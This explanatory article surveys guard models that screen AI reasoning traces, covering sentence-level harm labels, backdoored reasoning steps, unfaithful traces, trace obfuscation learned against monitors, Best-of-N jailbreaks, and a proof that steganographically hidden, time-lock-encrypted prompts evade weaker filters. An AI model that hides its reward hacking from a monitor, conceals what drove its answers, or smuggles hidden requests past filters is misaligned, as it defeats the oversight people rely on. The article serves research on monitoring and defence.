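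In strict mode, ReasoningShield wrongly flagged 10.4% of the safe traces. Many of those came from questions on sensitive subjects, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. On the replies in WildGuardTest, switching to permissive mode reduces the false positive rate from about 18% to about 3%, as calculated from the published precision and recall, but also reduces recall from 88% to 72%.

Li and colleagues also disguised 100 risky traces in five ways, including slang, random characters and an academic or poetic style. They report an F1 of 93.2% for ReasoningShield, but this set had no safe traces, so false alarms couldn't lower the score. Recall is more useful here, and it was 87.3% for ReasoningShield and 33.3% for Llama Guard 4. On traces lengthened to about 10,000 tokens, ReasoningShield's F1 was 89.7%.

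The guard's analyses seem useful for human reviewers. In a check, they pointed to real evidence of the risk in 89.2% of 120 risky traces and never attributed risk to harmless content in 80 safe traces. Those 80 were probably easier than the safe traces in the main test, since the guard wrongly flagged about one in ten of those.

All this writing takes time. The 3-billion-parameter ReasoningShield needed about 5.8 seconds per trace, while Llama Guard 3, which writes only a short verdict, needed 0.18 seconds per item. Faster software would shorten both times. By these timings, Llama Guard 3 could check about 30 windows, or 3,000 tokens, in the time ReasoningShield takes to check one trace, although Li and colleagues argue that checking a trace in windows takes more compute than a single pass with their guard. Checking in windows is less accurate but can be faster, and it lets a guard check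 each window as soon as the model has written it.

### A label for every sentence

*HarmThoughts*, which labels traces sentence by sentence, comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its developers took 1,018 traces that ReasoningShield's training set marks as harmful or potentially harmful, and split them into 56,931 sentences. Each sentence has one of 16 labels, which describe what it does in the reasoning instead of which topic it covers:

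| Role in the trace | Kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overriding the need to refuse; recasting the request as permissible; adding a warning while still helping |
| Enabling compliance | Giving the user a benign motive; adopting an unrestricted persona |
| Executing harm | Breaking the task into steps; supplying harmful knowledge; checking that it is accurate; getting around obstacles |
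| Concealing harm | Suggesting ways to avoid detection |
| Preserving safety | Noting a risk; offering a safe alternative; citing a law or rule |
| Neutral | Considering the user's intent; weighing ethics; filler |

A sentence's label can depend on what the model writes after it. Suppose a model writes that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution. If it then refuses, the sentence was a real caution, and its label is "risk acknowledgement". If it goes on to explain how to do the activity, the sentence was a disclaimer that covered for compliance, and its label is "performative safety". A guard reading the trace live doesn't yet have that later text.

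Eight people in two groups labelled 691 sentences, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset for $22.38, with the whole trace in its context each time. As a check, the developers compared how often each label appeared in the human and machine sets and found similar proportions. This is a weak test because two annotators can use a label equally often and still disagree about which sentences it applies to.

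The developers measured detectors by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels so that rare behaviours count as much as common ones. Linear probes, which use the model's activations, scored above 0.85 when separating only harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 labels. The best general-purpose model without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56. The best fine-tuned guard, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.64.

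Part of the shortfall comes from testing the detectors on each sentence separately, although some labels depend on the rest of the trace. The probes' first choice was right for about two-thirds of the sentences, and the correct label was among their top five about 97% of the time. A guard that only has to stop harmful text can manage with the simpler distinction. The finer labels matter more to a developer who wants to know why a model complied, since a model that reasons its way out of refusing needs a different fix from one whose reasoning never includes refusal as an option.

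*HarmThoughts* also reports that behaviours with opposite functions, such as noting a risk and overriding a refusal, correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations. This might help a probe tell them apart. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

### Stopping before the harm begins

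The developers used the sentence labels to check whether harmful traces contain warning signs before the model starts on the harmful task. They found the first sentence in each trace that carried out part of the task, then looked at the five sentences before it. In about 70% of the traces that had such a sentence, those five contained no caution, no attempt to override a refusal and no excuse for helping.

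A guard that relies on warning signs would therefore find none nearby in most of these traces. Where there is a sign, it may be a sentence like the one about illegality, which could just as well lead to a refusal. Stopping at every such sentence would cut off many traces that would have ended in a refusal.

The guard has to detect the harmful content itself and stop the model soon after it appears, which can still prevent most of the damage. The average trace in the dataset has 56 sentences, about 39 of them harmful. If a guard stopped the model three sentences after the first harmful one, at most four harmful sentences would get through. But false alarms add up, as they do when a guard scores every token. With a 1% false positive rate per sentence and independent errors, the guard would stop 43% of harmless 56-sentence traces.

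The 70% figure may not apply to other models. These traces came from four open models with weak safety training, and a better-trained model might hesitate more visibly. The developers also looked back only five sentences, so they would not have counted a warning ten sentences earlier. If a trace starts on the harmful task in its first sentence, there is no earlier sentence that could contain a warning. The dataset contains no traces from harmless conversations, so it can't be used to measure how often a guard trained on it would interrupt ordinary users.

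### Images and corrupted reasoning

Some traces are hard to judge without an image. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who gives a model an image of a locked electrical distribution box. The trace explains how to get past the lock, but the answer recommends calling a professional. A guard that checks only the question and the answer misses the instructions in the trace, and a text-only guard can't identify the kind of box.

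Their guard judges the image, question, trace and answer together. It is trained on 9,862 examples in much the same way as ReasoningShield, with the same three risk levels and labels from three voting models. The first stage uses the 4,625 examples on which all three models agreed, and the second uses the 4,950 on which they split two to one. The third uses 287 that experts settled after a three-way split, along with 726 that the guard still got wrong.

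On 2,000 test examples, the guard's average F1 was 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for Llama Guard 4. Fine-tuning on the agreed cases brought it to about 90.7%, so the two later stages added only 2.4 points. Preference training added much more to the small ReasoningShield guard, which suggests that the benefit varies a lot between projects.

Xiang and colleagues also gave text-only guards written captions in place of the images. On a set of jailbreaks that use images, ReasoningShield scored 88.9% with captions, and their own guard scored 92.4% with the images. They conclude that captions can't replace images. But Llama Guard 4, which also received the images, scored only 81.1% on that set. Training on traces under a similar policy apparently helped more there than access to the images.

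An attacker can also corrupt the reasoning itself. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers models with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants and a particular trigger activates. The trace still reads smoothly and the output looks harmless, but one of the steps doesn't follow from the evidence. For example, a coding assistant might call a necessary memory check "redundant" and leave it out. A hiring or compliance system might reject someone for an improper reason and then invent a missing qualification to justify it. Checking the text against a list of harm categories doesn't catch these failures, because nothing in it is offensive or dangerous to read.

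TraceGuard marks each step of a finished trace as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, then decides whether the trace has been tampered with. In one case, a problem requires 813 − 125, but a corrupted step changes this to 813 + 125. The later arithmetic is correct, so a guard that checks only calculations would accept the trace. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, TraceGuard missed the change because the surrounding text looked normal. Guo and colleagues then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding the faulty step as well as for reaching the right verdict.

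TraceGuard was tested on three kinds of attack: false premises or rules, hidden triggers that change how the model reasons, and conclusions with an invented justification. A verdict counted as correct only if the label on every step was also correct. A 4-billion-parameter TraceGuard scored 91.0% to 95.0% across the three attacks. GPT-OSS-20B scored 32.2% to 42.2% with no special training, and 76.4% to 81.1% when instructed to examine each step. GPT-5.6-Terra, with suitable instructions, scored over 99% on all three. A strong general-purpose model is therefore more accurate than TraceGuard, whose main advantages are that it can run quickly on a company's own hardware and doesn't send private reasoning to an outside provider.

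The same TraceGuard model also made some errors on harmless traces. It scored 99.5% on commonsense questions, 95.1% on symbolic ones and 90.6% on arithmetic, where it did slightly worse than before its training. These are all short puzzles, and a long legal or programming task would have many more steps where it could make a mistake. TraceGuard can't replace a guard that looks for harmful content, because every step in a working recipe for poison may be logically sound.

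### What a product can do after a flag

A flag on a trace leaves the developer with several choices, because the trace and the answer are separate. Suppose that a product handles 1,000 safe traces and its guard wrongly flags 10.4% of them, as ReasoningShield did in strict mode. The costs to users would be roughly as follows:

| Action | Safe traces affected | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | 104 | The answer |
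| Hide the flagged reasoning | 104 | Part of the trace |
| Show everyone a summary | 1,000 | The original trace |
| Insert a safety reminder into every trace | 1,000 | Some time, and occasionally the answer |

Stopping generation gives the strongest protection, since the model never writes the rest of the trace or the answer. Stopping wrongly is also the worst mistake for a harmless user, who may have waited minutes for a difficult task and has to start again.

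When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the model showed its reasoning, but Anthropic encrypted any part that safety systems flagged. Developers received that part as a block of "redacted thinking", which nobody outside Anthropic could read. A developer's program could send the block back with the next message so the model could continue from its earlier reasoning. If the flag was a mistake, the user still got the full answer but couldn't check how the model had reached it.

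OpenAI had gone further with o1 in 2024 and hidden the original trace from everyone. ChatGPT users saw a summary by a model that OpenAI had trained to leave out disallowed content. In the tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, 0.06% of summaries contained disallowed content when the answer did not. A false alarm does the user little harm under this arrangement, because the original trace would have been hidden anyway. But every user loses detail. A summary can skip the step where the reasoning went wrong, which matters to a programmer looking for an error or a student checking a proof.

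Summaries have since become common. Anthropic introduced them with Claude 4 in May 2025, using a separate model to condense long traces. Developers pay for the full trace even when they receive only the summary. Google also provides summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so some of the commercial "traces" researchers use to test guards may be summaries. Good results on those don't necessarily mean that a guard can read the original reasoning.

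The remaining option is to redirect the reasoning. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this without a separate classifier. Its system, ReasoningGuard, uses the protected model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, to find an early token that later tokens draw on unusually heavily. This token often marks the point where the model stops restating the question and starts working on it. The system inserts a reminder there in the model's own voice, starting with "Wait" and including a mention of being a responsible AI and a question about whether the model should be answering at all.

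The model then generates ten short continuations. The system keeps the one whose tokens give the most attention to the reminder, and the reasoning continues from there. In tests on a small DeepSeek-R1 model, continuations with high attention scores were nearly always safe, but many with low scores were safe too.

The position of the reminder greatly affects harmless users. Wang and colleagues measured this with XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, and reported two F1 scores for each position. Placing the reminder at the start of the trace gave scores of 0.37 and 0.56, which points to many needless refusals. Placing it after the first sentence gave 0.95 and 0.84, but weaker protection against harmful requests. The position chosen by attention gave 0.89 and 0.81 with much better protection, so it is a good compromise, though it still leads to somewhat more refusals than the most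 permissive setting.

The extra continuations made the same small model about 9% slower. This modest delay affects every request because ReasoningGuard runs without first checking for evidence of harm. CARE, which the Qwen team connected to its streaming guard, rewinds and redirects the model only after the guard flags something, so most harmless users wouldn't notice it. Both methods require control over the model as it generates text, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface usually doesn't have.

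## What a guard model cannot detect by reading text

### Traces that outsiders cannot read

A company that rents a reasoning model often can't read the model's reasoning trace, so the company's own guard can't screen it. Researchers have the same problem. *ReasoningShield* left OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Kimi k1.5 out of the first version of its dataset because their interfaces gave no access to the reasoning. Its later tests included commercial models, but some of what those models returned may have been summaries of their reasoning. Outsiders therefore know little about how well guards handle the original reasoning of the leading closed models.

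The developer of a closed model can still screen its reasoning trace, as OpenAI does with Astra. Customers can screen prompts, answers and an agent's actions, but they lose the early warning that an unsafe trace gives, and they have to trust the developer's guard without being able to test it.

Publishing every trace would solve the access problem but could make the traces less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a company with public traces has legal and reputational reasons to train its model until the traces look safe. They don't recommend for or against publishing. Sharing the original traces confidentially with a few outside testers would probably avoid much of that pressure, but it wouldn't help ordinary customers.

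### Traces that leave out what drove the answer

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer; in another, the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

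If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. The five hints that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. A second classifier put the figure at 82.6%. The rates depended heavily on the hint:

| Source of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
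|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second classifier searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the traces without a match to three judge models. A trace that mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds would match the keyword search but might fail Claude's stricter test. This probably explains most of the gap in that row. A mention may be enough reason for a guard to flag a trace for a closer look, so the higher figures may be more relevant.

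Faithfulness also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Young's hints were more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have raised the rates. Each model also answered each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. The sixth hint only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and it changed 186 answers out of 5,976. If chance produces about that many changes, it has little effect on most of the table but could account for a substantial part of the 650 in the first row.

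Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Even an imperfect trace can therefore reveal much more than the answer, and a customer who can't read the trace loses most of that evidence.

How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on the guard's job. A guard that keeps weapon instructions off a user's screen can block them whether or not they influenced the answer. But a guard that checks why a hiring system rejected someone, or whether a coding agent is cheating, relies on the trace to reflect the real reasons, so a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

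Reasoning traces can be wrong even when nothing pushes the model to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined reasoning on grade-school maths problems, with no monitor involved, and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A guard that reads such a trace gets a mistaken account of how the model reached its answer.

Korbak and colleagues argue that some reasoning has to appear in the trace. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and it can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and then processing it. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which the model uses as working memory. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack probably requires such a chain, so the model would have to write down at least part of the plan.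 However, that part may not be incriminating, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models maths problems to solve without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable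 are weakening.

One remedy is to get the model to write more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response made the model easier to monitor. Another remedy is to use evidence other than text. Linear probes do this, as does the classifier that Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which uses how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer.

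### How training can make traces look harmless

Reasoning training normally rewards only the final answer, not the contents of the trace. Korbak and colleagues value this because the trace can then contain things that training penalizes in answers, such as an intention to cheat. If a developer penalizes the model whenever a guard flags the trace, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the penalty alone doesn't favour the honest option.

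*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a monitor that read its reasoning trace. The training tasks allowed reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. After training, the model reward hacked almost whenever it could, and the monitor flagged almost none of its reasoning. The same happened on tasks it hadn't been trained on, including a medical one. The researchers published the clearest examples from four runs, so the typical effect may be weaker.

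They also found that training on outputs alone could lead to traces that hid bad behaviour, and that this too carried over to new tasks. Training can therefore affect a model's traces even if the developer never shows one to a guard. Korbak and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a model uses the same parameters to produce its trace and its answer, so training it to make its answers look good may also change its traces.

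A reward for the answer also reinforces the trace that led to it. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the change to the parameters θ after each attempt is proportional to:

*R*(*a*) × ∇ [ln P(*z* | *x*) + ln P(*a* | *x*, *z*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is the trace, *a* is the answer and *R* is the reward. ∇ is the direction in which to change θ to increase the quantity in brackets. The reward depends only on the answer, but the first term in the brackets also makes the whole trace more likely.

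Suppose half of a model's traces openly discuss cheating and half look harmless, and that answers pass an output guard 40% of the time after an open trace and 80% of the time after a harmless-looking one. If each round of training reproduces traces in proportion to how often their answers pass, the harmless-looking share grows from 50% to 67% after one round and 80% after two. Some of this may be real improvement, because traces without a plan to cheat often lead to honest answers. But wherever the output guard misses cheating, the training also favours traces that don't mention it.

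Training can select for cheating that a monitor misses even when it doesn't reward the model for looking harmless. Korbak and colleagues describe a developer who uses a trace monitor to find flaws in training tasks, fixes them and trains the model again. Over many training runs, the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor doesn't catch.

Rewarding shorter traces seems to do less damage than penalizing flagged content, which, unlike a limit on length, specifies what the model should leave out. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding shorter traces on three reasoning models and found that shortening did not always make the traces less useful for oversight. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment with a length penalty in which models learned to reward hack by reasoning in Chinese,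 so a developer still has to check the result.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the trace *Z* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

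*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a coding model leaves a security flaw in half of its programs at random, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the next program has one. The mutual information between the trace and the presence of a flaw is also 1 bit if the trace always shows whether the program has a flaw, and 0 if the traces are the same with or without one.

The method uses no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular guard. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. High mutual information doesn't guarantee that a guard can understand the trace, though, because a meaningless code word that appeared before every flawed program would also provide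 1 bit.

Models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning traces is also changing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little such control. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it, so the limitation reported in March is not a lasting safeguard.

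### Whether developers should filter traces

Filtering reasoning traces can keep harmful details from users and stop some harmful answers early. The argument against it is that a filter sets a standard for what a trace should look like, and a developer may end up training the model to meet it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's March 2025 recommendation against applying "strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" (reasoning traces) of frontier models.

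Much of this disagreement disappears once the developer separates filtering what users see from training on the guard's verdict:

| What the developer does with a flag on a trace | Pressure on future traces |
|---|---|
| Hides the flagged passage from the user | None |
| Stops the current response | None |
| Lowers the model's reward during training | Direct |
| Leaves flagged traces out of the next model's training data | Indirect |
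| Chooses the training run with the fewest flags | Indirect |

Hiding a passage doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't teach the model to write differently. A developer can show users a filtered copy, keep the original for monitoring and exclude the guard's verdicts from the reward system. The risk comes later, if false alarms annoy customers and the company decides that the cheapest solution is to train the model to write traces its guard won't flag.

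Korbak and colleagues accept that training on traces might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think a developer might reasonably choose it if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the trace only slightly less informative. The improvement is hard to measure, however, because a model that has learned to write cleaner traces will look better on any test that relies on them. A developer would need other evidence, such as the model's actions or activations, before deciding to train on traces. Without that evidence, it is safer to filter the displayed trace and leave the original unchanged.

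### Why a weaker filter cannot catch every prompt

The problems so far concern traces, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that also applies to prompts and answers. Some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but impossible to solve without a long computation.

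The best-known puzzle of this kind starts with a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To solve it, someone has to compute:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after dividing by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

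For example, if *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes 2^4 = 16 at once. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, and the creator can choose *t* so that the protected model has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request form a string of bits that looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The attacker hides those bits in an ordinary prompt generated by a language model. The model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, but the attacker uses the bits instead. If "sunny", "rainy", "windy" and "cold" are equally likely to come next, the choice of word can carry two bits. The finished prompt has practically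 the same statistical pattern as any other text from that model.

The model in the proof recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter receives only a harmless-looking prompt and doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle. If it could reliably tell these prompts from ordinary ones, it could also be used to tell a puzzle from random bits without the long computation, which the proof assumes is impossible.

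The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't inspect the model's internals while screening, and accepts a large and varied supply of harmless prompts. A product that offers users only ten fixed questions wouldn't be vulnerable, because there would be nowhere to hide the message. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by arguing that if a filter were as capable as the model, a company could use the filter in the model's place. They also ask how anyone would know that such a capable filter was safe.

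Ball and colleagues show that rewording each prompt can also fail to destroy the hidden bits, because an attacker may be able to hide the message with a watermark, a statistical pattern that survives some editing. A filter limited to those edits can't remove it. They also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power than the model can't recognize the harmful prompts. This result relies on a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

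Their result for answers is more abstract. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can calculate how harmful an answer will be, and that this can be learned only from the outside world. They then construct a model whose harmful answers a filter cannot distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize, so the result has little bearing on plain bomb-making instructions. It is more relevant to cases like one of their own examples, a long business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

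The proofs by Ball and colleagues rule out a guarantee that an outside filter will work for every possible model, but they don't show how often a filter fails on the models that people use. This result is narrower than the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. The model in the main proof looks for hidden messages in every prompt and spends a long time decoding them, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. With an ordinary model, an attacker would usually have to include instructions for decoding the message, and a guard could flag those.

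The result about prompts also doesn't rule out other guards. Once the model has decoded the request and written a harmful answer in plain language, an output guard can read that answer. If the model writes the decoded request in its trace, a trace guard can read it there. The proofs don't cover linear probes, which use the model's internal activations. In self-assessment, the judge is a model strong enough to solve the puzzle.

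The underlying weakness is real, however, since even simple ciphers caused large drops in good guards' scores on TRACE. A filter that stops nearly all attackers is still worth having, because most people who want to misuse a model can't design an attack like the one in the proof.

### Harm spread over many requests

A guard model that checks each exchange separately can't detect harm that comes from combining harmless answers. Someone planning invoice fraud could ask for a list of typical jobs in an accounts department, a polite payment reminder and instructions for registering a web address. Passing all three is correct, because they are ordinary office requests and blocking them would make the product useless for honest customers. The attacker can then combine the answers outside the product, so a better classifier for single exchanges wouldn't prevent the harm.

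A guard that checks each request separately can also miss an attack that relies on repetition. Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting past the guard, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 would succeed, even though the guard's 99% recall would look excellent on a benchmark. Anyone who looked at the 300 requests together would easily recognize the attack.

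The practical answer is to link evidence across an account. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that such a user is three times as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of request. If the requests are independent, the odds that a user who has sent *k* of them is an attacker are:

odds = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3^*k*

One request raises the probability only to about 0.03%, but eight raise it to about 40% and ten to about 86%. This calculation is too optimistic for real traffic because legitimate security work can produce the same run of requests, so someone still has to review the cases the monitor finds.

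To do any of this, the company has to store conversations. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept and preferred zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026 after working on it with more than 100 customers.

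Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer login details. When they find a worrying pattern, they alert the customer directly, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the system entered public beta in November.

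This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password, since the bank knows who should be doing what. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find staff to review the alerts. The arrangement looks weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alerts go to the organization with the most reason to ignore them.

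The system can also link requests only within the records it can analyse. An attacker can wait until earlier requests have dropped out of the window, open accounts that appear unrelated, or get some of the pieces from another company's model. A longer window would catch slower attacks but require customers to store sensitive data for longer. Anthropic has published no detection rates for the system, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much misuse it catches that a guard checking one exchange at a time would miss.
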